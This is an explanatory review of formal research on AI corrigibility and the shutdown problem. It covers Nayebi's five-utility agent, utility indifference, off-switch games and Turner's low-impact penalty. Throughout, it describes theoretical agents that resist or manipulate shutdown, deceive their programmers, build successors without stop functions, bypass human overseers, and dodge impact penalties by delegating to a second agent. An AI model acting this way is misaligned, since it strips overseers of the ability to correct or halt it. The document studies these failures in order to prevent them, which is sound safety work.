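# Aran Nayebi's corrigibility proposal and earlier research on off-switches and low impact

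## The shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues left open

An artificial agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its makers, including shutdown. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University describes an agent with five ranked goals and proves that its best policy in a formal game with an off switch is to wait for a human to decide. Nayebi revised the abstract in November 2025 to call this "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". The problem goes back to a 2015 workshop paper in which Soares and three colleagues tried the methods they had and left it "wide open".

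The shutdown problem concerns idealised agents called expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads there, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest total. This procedure tends to produce resistance to shutdown, even though it doesn't mention survival. Suppose a machine's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. It expects to make 100 if it runs all day and 10 if someone switches it off in the morning, and it assigns a probability of one half to being switched off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 55 paperclips. Jamming the switch takes effort that would otherwise have made five paperclips, so it is worth 95.

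A shutdown routine in the code is little help if the machine can edit its code. The Arbital article *Utility indifference* explains that a program that still searches for ways to make paperclips will find that deleting the routine is one of them. The machine has a similar reason to resist attempts to change its goal, because a future in which it pursues a different goal looks poor when judged by its current one.

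In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues described an AI agent that cooperates with correction. Three of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford. Their corrigible agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself. They used shutdown, a crude form of correction that is simple enough to formalise, as their test case.

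The paper rejects two obvious remedies before it gets to any mathematics. The first is to add penalties to the utility function for deceiving the programmers, blocking the shutdown button or building an agent without one. Soares and colleagues reply that the penalties leave the underlying motive in place, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to counter the heating coil. An agent that maximises one utility function, and believes its programmers meant it to have another, still gains if they think all is well. If deception is penalised, the agent will just look for exotic ways to influence their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues consider the search itself a fault, even if everyone expects it to fail, because it means that the programmers have built a computer to look for something that would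 harm them if it were found.

The other remedy is to leave the agent uncertain about its utility function, so that it has a reason to listen. It may then accept some changes to its apparent preferences, but it will not accept a correction to the way it settles the uncertainty. If the programmers tell it to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, whatever that involves, they may count on voicing their dissatisfaction if things go wrong. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Both warnings are relevant to later work. The off-switch game of 2017 relies on a robot's uncertainty about what a human wants, and one of Nayebi's five goals penalises false statements.

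### Two utilities and a button

The formal model has three moments. The agent takes a first action. The programmers then press the button or leave it, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes a last action. The programmers have written a utility function for the normal task, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a second one, U_S, which rewards shutting down. (The authors concede that having U_S ready to hand is unrealistic. An agent halfway through a construction project could endanger bystanders by dropping the controls of its heavy machinery, and could need days to dismantle the site.) The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements, here in Nayebi's numbering:

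- **S1.** The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- **S2.** It does not try to prevent the press.
- **S3.** It does not press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
- **S4.** It builds only sub-agents and successors that also obey shutdown commands.
- **S5.** Otherwise it pursues the normal goal, U_N.

The list is narrower than the preceding definition of corrigibility. For example, S1 to S5 do not require the agent to repair a broken button.

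The simplest combination uses U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S if someone presses it. It fails because the agent compares the two branches and steers towards the richer one. Suppose the normal task is worth 10 and the programmers will press with probability one half. For a price of 1, which comes off the normal task, the agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Its expected utility then depends on how much U_S pays for a shutdown:

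| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Pay to prevent the press | Pay to cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes the top row. If an action makes the press less likely but comes at a loss to the agent, the agent still prefers it whenever shutdown yields less than some threshold, which is 7.75 in this example. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where the agent accepts a loss to cause the press once shutdown yields more than a threshold, here 10.25. An agent that cannot reach its own button may deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it.

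The agent leaves the button alone if the shutdown payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25, so a careful designer could aim for 10. But this safe range narrows as manipulation takes less off the agent's payoff (if it takes off 0.1, the range is only about 9.78 to 10.03). The range also shifts with the value of the normal task. If a windfall suddenly makes that task worth 30, a shutdown payoff of 10 is far too low.

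### Utility indifference and its failures

Armstrong's answer was to let the payoff adjust itself. Under utility indifference the agent receives U_N if the button stays unpressed, and U_S plus a correction f if someone presses it. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the correction depends on the first action, a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

E stands for the expected value, given the action and whether the button is pressed. The first term compensates for the normal utility the agent loses through shutdown, and the second cancels the utility it expects from U_S. The agent therefore expects E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] whether or not the button is pressed. In the example above, it scores 10 for leaving the button alone and 9 for either kind of interference, regardless of U_S. Once someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because f is fixed by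 then and only U_S can still vary. S1 holds, and so does S5 on a natural reading.

S4 fails completely. For example, an agent might have to write software for heavy machinery, where including a stop function lowers its utility by 0.01. Machinery that keeps running after a press scores −1,000 under U_S, and a clean stop scores 0. With the stop function, the correction is 9.99, so the agent expects 9.99 after a press. Without it, the correction rises to 1,010, which cancels the −1,000 and leaves 10. The agent therefore leaves out the stop function to gain 0.01, and nobody can stop the machinery. Theorem 6 shows that the agent does this however small the gain and however great the damage to shutdown.

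The problem seems to be a conflict between requirements rather than a mistake in the formula. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button has to take the cheaper software. To satisfy S4, it must give up some of S5, but Soares and colleagues don't settle how much. They note that satisfying S4 "at all costs" won't work either, since the agent might then spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it can shut down. This objection poses a difficulty for any design that, like Nayebi's, puts safety strictly above the task.

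The other failure arises because, before the press, the agent evaluates its options as if the button were certain to stay unpressed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets 10 (heads) or nothing (tails). If it does nothing, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent, assuming no press, treats heads as certain and calculates an expected utility of 10. It therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues describe this as an incentive to "manage the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. The agent behaves as though committing to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news.

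An arm and a coin are harmless enough, but an agent with no access to its button could commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment so that humans press the button in response, which violates S3. The agent also has reason to violate S2, because it gains by removing anything that would lead to a press after good news, including its programmers' tendency to react that way. Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of hypotheticals might fix this failure, one that considers what an action would cause and ignores what is merely correlated with it. Arbital describes an attempt at this by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, and reports a suspicion that their agent might misbehave because it gives the actual world a probability at or near zero. Soares and colleagues had no similar idea for supplying the missing incentive under S4.

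### Claims of a solution, and a sharper statement of the problem

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Koen Holtman claimed to have closed the main gaps. Holtman traced part of the problem to the 2015 model's placement of the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman's version puts the function inside the world and, when the shutdown button is pressed, adds a balancing term equal to the value of continuing as normal minus the value of the shutdown goal.

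The test case is a simulated car factory. A petrol car earns 2 before people press the button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent can divert a tenth of its production to lobbying people to press the button later, and it does so unless the balancing term is included. At every level of lobbying power tested, the agent with the term builds petrol cars until people press the button at the end of the sixth step, then switches to electric cars.

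Holtman concludes that the agent meets all five requirements and a sixth, that it keep the equipment it will need for shutdown. But the proofs cover only S1 and S5. They assume that the agent always picks an action that leaves its reward function intact, that rewards do not depend on which agent computes them, and that the physics of the world does not depend on which reward function the agent holds. S2 and S3 depend on engineering that puts the agent at some disadvantage if it tampers with the button, and on a normal goal that contains no separate motive to touch it.

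For S4, there is a proof that the agent has an incentive to preserve the shutdown part of its own reward function. For sub-agents, there is mainly an expectation that advanced agents will prefer helpers they can stop. This expectation doesn't cover a helper that builds only engines, because the shutdown goal counts only finished cars. The assumption that the reward function stays intact can also fail. In one simulation, a visitor's offer of six free petrol cars is enough to make the agent delete the balancing term.

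Other alignment researchers have disputed how much such proofs establish. The formalism provides a clear signal for "button pressed", but a learned model of the world may not contain one, and a single binary input cannot show whether a person or a falling rock pressed the button. One possible answer is to have any press stop the agent, whatever the cause, and accept an occasional needless halt. That seems a sensible engineering choice, but making it means conceding that the theorems are about a formal property that leaves out much of what people mean by corrigibility. Holtman also reports that an agent can satisfy all six requirements and still do some lobbying for other reasons.

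The problem remained open. According to *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, researchers at MIRI and elsewhere have run into "a variety of messy obstacles" even in simple toy models. Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers making shutdown the AI's primary goal, which would give the AI the motive that S3 forbids. Nayebi also treats the problem as open because earlier proposals only partly meet the requirements. Nayebi objects that utility indifference ensures neither honesty nor inheritance by successors. Nayebi's own one-round theorem doesn't address S4 either, since a single round doesn't include successors.

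The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the most exact account of the difficulty in *The shutdown problem* (2024), which proves three theorems about a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers. The theorems concern preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over whole courses of events.

The First Theorem takes an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely, where the choice changes nothing else. If it prefers staying on, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it prefers shutdown it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that:

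- the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer;
- it thinks at least one step ahead;
- it does not care, in itself, whether it tampered with the button;
- moving probability between things it ranks equally makes no difference to it;
- its preferences are transitive, so that ranking X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, means ranking X at least as high as Z;
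- it prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers.

An agent with no preference about whether the button is pressed would escape this problem, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom be so neutral. The theorem keeps the assumptions of transitivity and independence from other options, and adds completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover zero to five facts in a short life or a long one and, for either length, prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of them, so in at least 30 it would gain from the button being pressed or from it not being pressed.

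The Third Theorem takes into account that tampering uses resources. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of other options, and that the agent is indifferent between histories with the same shutdown time and the same utility at every step. Under these assumptions, a patient agent, meaning one that will give up some utility now for more later, will in some cases sacrifice utility early on to prevent or cause a later press of the shutdown button. For example, if the fact-finder prefers 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, and is indifferent between an idle step before shutdown and immediate shutdown, it will forgo the 50 facts to stay on and collect the 101. More patience makes an agent more useful, but it also makes the agent willing to sacrifice more utility to influence whether the button is pressed.

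Anyone who claims a solution must therefore be able to name the condition their agent breaks. Armstrong's indifferent agent breaks independence from other options, and Thornley has been exploring agents with incomplete preferences. Nayebi's definitions imply that the five-goal agent breaks the third condition of the First Theorem, because its top-ranked goal scores the move itself, giving +1 for waiting and −1 for disabling the switch and acting.

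Thornley considers that solution but doubts that training can reliably produce it. An agent trained not to block a button may learn only to avoid the methods it encountered in training, and may still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its aversion may also be too weak to restrain it when an unusually good opportunity arises. In Nayebi's formal game, the assistant has three moves, one of which is defined as disabling the switch, and the weights make the penalty for that move large enough to deter it. An agent without such a definition has to learn what counts as disabling a switch.

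## From the off-switch game to an agent rewarded for waiting

Soares and colleagues tried to make shutdown acceptable to an agent by adjusting its payoffs. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, instead left the agent unsure of what people want, so that it would learn something useful if someone pressed the shutdown button. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) modelled this as a game between a robot and a human.

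The robot is considering one action and moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the off switch. The action is worth U_a to the human, and shutdown is worth 0. The human knows U_a, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility.

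Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. A rational human allows the action exactly when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6. Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Waiting helps only because the human's choice depends on the action's value. If something unrelated to that value decided whether the action went ahead, waiting would be worth at most 0.2.

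If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e, or 0.6 − e. At an error rate of 40% this falls to 0.2, the value of acting without waiting, and at higher error rates the robot does better to bypass the human. A robot that is certain the action is good gets 1 by acting and 1 − e by waiting, so it is indifferent if the human is perfect and bypasses any human who isn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing the human is sometimes right. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch.

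They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, together with a robot whose belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 gives the robot's gain from waiting as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of approval rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. A designer could strengthen the incentive to wait by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but in the paper's simulations this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

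### Where the incentive to wait runs out

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow the robot any belief about the action's value, and replace the human's overall error rate with separate rates for good and bad actions. If the human wrongly blocks a fraction k of good actions and wrongly allows a fraction m of bad ones, waiting in the example is worth 0.6(1 − k) − 0.4m. The robot therefore won't defer to a human who blocks more than two thirds of the good actions, even if that human stops every bad one.

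Theorem 1 also assumes that the robot's model of human values is sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens if the programmers have made a mistake in that model. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, and so values the bad version of the risky action at +54. The error and the bad version occur together 5% of the time. Those cases alone lose the human 2.5 on average, more than the 2 that the human can gain at best.

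Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can recommend the safe action, shut down any robot that does otherwise, and earn 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can give the command, it takes that route and the human suffers losses again. Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on one small, verified module, and that the robot should have no incentive to remove that module even if much of its other programming is wrong.

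Another problem is that the robot has a reason to wait only while it can still learn something from the human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, and others at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute between MIRI and the Berkeley group, gives the example of an AI that aims to serve human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Like the 2015 paper's agent that investigates which drugs satisfy people most, this AI asks people only about the detail it is unsure of, here the colour, and disregards their objections to the plan. Once it knows the colour, it has no reason to consult them at all.

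Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the off-switch is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example above, waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 0.5. A robot that could disable its switch and then discover the action's true value for itself would get 0.6.

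Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the fault lies in the AI's starting assumptions. If those assumptions give some probability to what people truly value, and the AI learns correctly, then an AI that has learned everything and still resists shutdown is right to resist. That seems correct, but people want an off switch largely because they might have got the starting assumptions wrong, which is Carey's argument again.

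Even a sound model and a rational human are not enough if each side knows something the other doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the human and the assistant separate, incomplete views of the situation. In one example, the human wants to delete some files and the assistant has obtained code to do it. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

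| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, and the pair earn 1 on average. They earn 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This is their unique best strategy, so even a perfectly rational human who shares the assistant's goal would want it to bypass the switch half the time.

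Always waiting is optimal again if the human knows everything the assistant knows, but Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can also make the assistant wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking if the human sees the whole number. Seeing the whole number lets the pair avoid the single worst combination and run the code in all the others, but only if the assistant waits less.

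Messages have a similarly uneven effect. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, it can always wait without loss, and in the file example the pair would earn 2. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant has too few possible messages to report everything, and adding one more takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

### Five utilities and their weights

Nayebi keeps the three moves and the incomplete views, and lets the assistant send messages. The messages come from a finite formal language whose sentences describe the state of the world and the assistant's observations, so each is either true or false. The task payoff is u_a(S) if the action goes ahead in state S and u_o(S) if it doesn't, and both lie between −B and B.

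The larger change is in what the assistant maximises. The shared payoff becomes the last of five separate utilities, or heads. In the workshop version of February 2026 they are:

- **U1, deference:** +1 if the assistant waits, −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
- **U2, switch access:** −|P(the switch works after inaction) − P(the switch works after the actual move)|, using the assistant's own beliefs.
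- **U3, truthfulness:** +1 if every sentence the assistant sends is true, −1 otherwise.
- **U4, caution:** a penalty between 0 and −1 for side effects, adapted from Turner's attainable utility preservation.
- **U5, the task:** u_a(S) if the action goes ahead, u_o(S) if not.

Nayebi wants a lexicographic ordering, in which a lower goal counts only between options that are equal on every higher one. The assistant in fact maximises a weighted sum, α₁U1 + α₂U2 + α₃U3 + α₄U4 + α₅U5, with positive weights in descending order. Three conditions on the gaps between the weights make the sum behave like a ranking where the proof needs it to:

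- **W1:** α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- **W2:** α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- **W3:** α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) α₅

The proof requires c_min to be the mildest nonzero penalty U4 can impose. If B = 1 and c_min = −0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions, because 34 exceeds 33.5, 22 exceeds 11.5, and 21 exceeds 20.

Suppose the robot that was certain its action was good now has these weights and faces a human who always presses OFF. Suppose also that it sends no false messages and causes no side effects. If it waits, it scores 34 for deference, 22 for truthfulness and 0 for the task, a total of 56. If it acts at once, it scores at most −34 + 22 + 1 = −11, before any penalty for disabling the switch. The robot therefore waits, even though it is certain that the human is wrong and expects to gain nothing on the task.

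Theorem 1 extends this to every optimal policy in the one-round game. The proof, in the appendix to Nayebi's longer version, works by replacement. It takes a policy that sometimes does the wrong thing, changes only that behaviour, and compares the lowest score possible after the change with the highest possible before it. With the example weights, the comparisons are:

| Replacement | Lowest score after | Highest score before | Guaranteed gain |
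|---|---|---|---|
| Acting or switching off → waiting | −10 | −11 | 1 |
| False message → true or empty message | 34 | 13 | 21 |
| Message with side effects → message with none | 55 | 54.9 | 0.1 |

In the first row, an assistant that waits scores at worst 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10, if it also lies, causes the greatest possible side effects and fails at the task. An assistant that doesn't wait scores at best −34 + 22 + 1 = −11, if it tells the truth, causes no side effects and succeeds. Any policy that sometimes fails to wait would therefore score higher by waiting instead, so it isn't optimal. The second row assumes that the assistant waits, and the third that it waits and tells the truth.

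By the end of the proof, U5 determines only which message the assistant sends, among those that are true and have no side effects. Nayebi counts this as satisfying S5, the requirement to pursue the normal goal. This works well in the file example, where the assistant does best by reporting which kind of code it has, provided the report incurs no penalty. But the assistant also chooses which truths to leave out based on U5. If U5 contains a mistake, those omissions may lead the human to approve something harmful. Nayebi relies on U4 to block true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes.

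### A different reason to wait

In the Berkeley game, the agent waits because waiting can lead to a better result for the human, so it has no reason to wait when the human has nothing to add. Nayebi's assistant is rewarded for waiting itself. The theorem therefore holds whatever the human is like and however information is divided between the two, and learning more cannot undermine it. It also holds under Carey's sign error if the error is confined to U5, because the proof assumes nothing about U5 except that it lies between −B and B.

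The same feature has a drawback. A driverless car with these weights would wait for the toddler's decision. In the file example, an assistant that could not send messages would always wait, and the pair would earn 1 instead of a possible 1.75. Nayebi presents robustness to imperfect humans as an advantage over the earlier games, and for a safety mechanism it probably is one. But the assistant can no longer tell a competent overseer from an incompetent one, or at least has no reason to act on the difference.

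The rules of the game also settle part of the shutdown problem. In the 2015 model, the agent takes a last action after the programmers press the button, so its utilities have to make it choose shutdown. In Nayebi's one-round game, as in the Berkeley game, the assistant has no move after the human replies OFF. In Theorem 1, Nayebi counts S1, shutting down when asked, as satisfied because the assistant waits for the reply, and assumes that it then stops. This assumption is much like the hard-coded obedience in Carey's example, where the faulty robot found a way around the button. In Nayebi's game, the assistant can get around the off-switch only by acting at once, which U1 penalises.

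Nayebi could prove the same theorem without U2, the head that seems to protect the switch. U2's weight appears in none of the three conditions. Nayebi argues that an assistant that always waits never disables the switch, so U2 is zero throughout.

In the older text, U2 was zero after every move, so it could not affect the assistant's choices. Nayebi defined the set of shutdown states to include every state that follows when the assistant waits and the human replies OFF. The test of a working switch was whether waiting and an OFF reply led into that set. This was true by definition, so even a disconnected switch would have passed.

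In the 2026 version, Nayebi fixes the test by giving each state a flag that marks the agent as ON or OFF. The switch works only if an OFF reply leads to a state with the flag at OFF. A broken switch can now fail the test, and with the example weights, the assistant loses 23 points for disabling a switch that was sure to work. Nayebi's claim that waiting leaves U2 at zero now also requires that no action the human approves will damage the switch. Because U2 measures change in either direction, it would penalize an approved action that mended a broken switch as much as one that broke a working switch, although Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to tend to make such repairs.

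### Corrigibility without benefit

An assistant that always waits helps only if the human decides well. In the first example of this section, waiting is worth 0.6 − e, where e is the human's error rate. The Berkeley robot stops waiting when e exceeds 40%, but Nayebi's assistant keeps waiting. Once e exceeds 60%, the value of waiting is negative, and the human would have been better off without the assistant.

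Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give three conditions that together guarantee a result no worse than neutral:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human asks.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the evidence available to the human, letting the agent continue looks worse than stopping it.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least zero.

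The proof has two cases. If continuing looks worse than shutdown, the human asks for shutdown and the agent shuts down. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown, judging by the human's evidence. The average result therefore cannot fall below the value of shutdown, which caution keeps at zero or above. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never dare to turn it off.

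The conditions don't exclude every kind of manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall outcome was still beneficial.

Nayebi's Proposition 2 shows that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other. In the example of corrigibility without benefit, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant waits, tells the truth, receives approval, and produces −2. In the example of benefit without corrigibility, an assistant disables its switch and performs an action that is always slightly good. The first example violates caution as well as vigilance, since even shutdown does harm, but a failure of vigilance is enough to prevent benefit. If shutdown is worth 0 and the action −1, a human who approves everything still ends up with −1.

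Proposition 3 restores the benefit by assuming vigilance and caution. Nayebi derives obedience from the assistant's waiting, then applies Carey and Everitt's result to conclude that the expected value of U5 is at least zero. Under the repaired definition, the step from waiting to obedience also requires a switch that initially works, because waiting beside a broken switch doesn't produce shutdown.

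Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that the human is vigilant, for example by not deceiving or distracting the human. They propose an algorithm that imposes this as a constraint, but they acknowledge that applying it directly would require knowing the human's true utility function, and a designer who knew that could simply build an agent to maximise it. Nayebi's U1 to U4 don't require this knowledge, which is an advantage, but the design has to assume that the human is vigilant. U3 stops the assistant from lying, but a human who has all the relevant facts and still approves a harmful action fails the vigilance condition.

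## Turner's low-impact penalty and Nayebi's fourth utility

Nayebi's U4 penalizes side effects to guard against lasting damage when a human approves the wrong action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) developed the underlying method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), for agents with badly written reward functions. Designers can correct a reward function once they see its effects, but the correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked expensive equipment.

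Nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. Turner and colleagues therefore give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. Broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have written. An agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one.

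For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for each round of delay. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises its task reward R minus a share of this penalty:

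R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and the coefficient λ sets how heavily impact is penalized. Suppose the agent could collect 50 for each of two auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and an action worth 1 to the task would change these figures to 30 and 60. The penalty is 20 + 10 = 30 and the scale is 100. At λ = 0.67 the action scores about 0.8, so the agent takes it. At λ = 4 it scores −0.2, so the agent does nothing.

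The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the robot's ability to pursue goals, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, a robot that hides in the factory becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would let it hide. Relative reachability, an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues, has this weakness because it only penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

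### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, each with one tempting side effect. The agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing human, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that would destroy it, or block a pallet on its way to a human. The AUP agents had 30 random auxiliary goals, γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The full version used a model of the world to look nine steps ahead, and each variant changed one design choice.

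| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
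| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

In the off-switch world, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and it can't reach its goal without doing so, so the best result is to earn nothing. AUP without a model failed because of a delayed effect. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for every round the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can collect 250. If it waits one step, it can still collect 249, because Q is calculated as if the agent will then pursue the auxiliary goal as well as possible, and so disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between disabling the switch and leaving it alone is far larger. The full version avoids this by comparing the action followed by idleness with idleness throughout, which leaves the agent on in the first case and off in the second.

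The last two columns show why the baseline matters. An agent penalized for differences from the starting state has a reason to stop changes that were happening anyway, so it blocked the pallet. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent keeps being penalized for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken, so it collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used this baseline and penalized gains. The tests are therefore better evidence for those design choices than for random auxiliary goals.

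In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later tested the penalty in SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed green patterns, which did not affect its reward. Its one auxiliary goal was the output of a small neural network trained on 100,000 frames of random exploration. After five or six million training steps, it caused 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% as many side effects as an ordinary agent on the four tasks. It earned less reward than the ordinary agent only on the third task. On the second, where new cells kept appearing at random, it earned 11% more.

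These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, though Turner and colleagues tested the agents in their training environments. When λ was five times its usual final value, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### Evasion, and Turner's later view

Stuart Armstrong, who devised utility indifference, pointed out a way around AUP. The penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent could build a second agent to do the task without restraint. If the second agent also kept the first one's abilities close to the baseline, the penalty would stay small however much the second agent changed the world.

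Turner later lost confidence in the approach. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents AUP as a way to reduce impact but offers no method that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner calls AUP "pointless for AGI [artificial general intelligence] alignment" and regrets not dropping impact measures sooner. The post gives no specific technical objection, but Turner had raised a strategic one while still working on impact measures. *Can we get impact measurement right?* argues that if people can build powerful AI but can't align it, the first person to weaken the penalty too far or discard it "ends the game". That seems right, but it applies to almost any safety method that developers can leave out.

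*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) continues work on AUP by adjusting λ while the system runs, to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### What Nayebi's version measures

Nayebi extends AUP to an assistant that can't see the whole state of the world. There are n auxiliaries, each a function uᵢ of the state with a value between 0 and 1, and U4 is minus the average change in their expected values:

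U4 = −(1/n) Σ |E∅[uᵢ] − E′[uᵢ]|

E∅ uses the assistant's beliefs about the next state if it does nothing. E′ uses its beliefs after its actual move and the human's reply, so it includes the effects of an approved action.

| | Turner and colleagues | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity compared | Reward the agent could still collect for each goal | Expected value of each auxiliary one step ahead |
| View of the world | The agent observes the state | The agent has beliefs about a hidden state |
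| Baseline | Doing nothing at this step | Doing nothing at this step (2026 version) |
| Relation to the task | Impact is subtracted at price λ | Impact ranks above the task |

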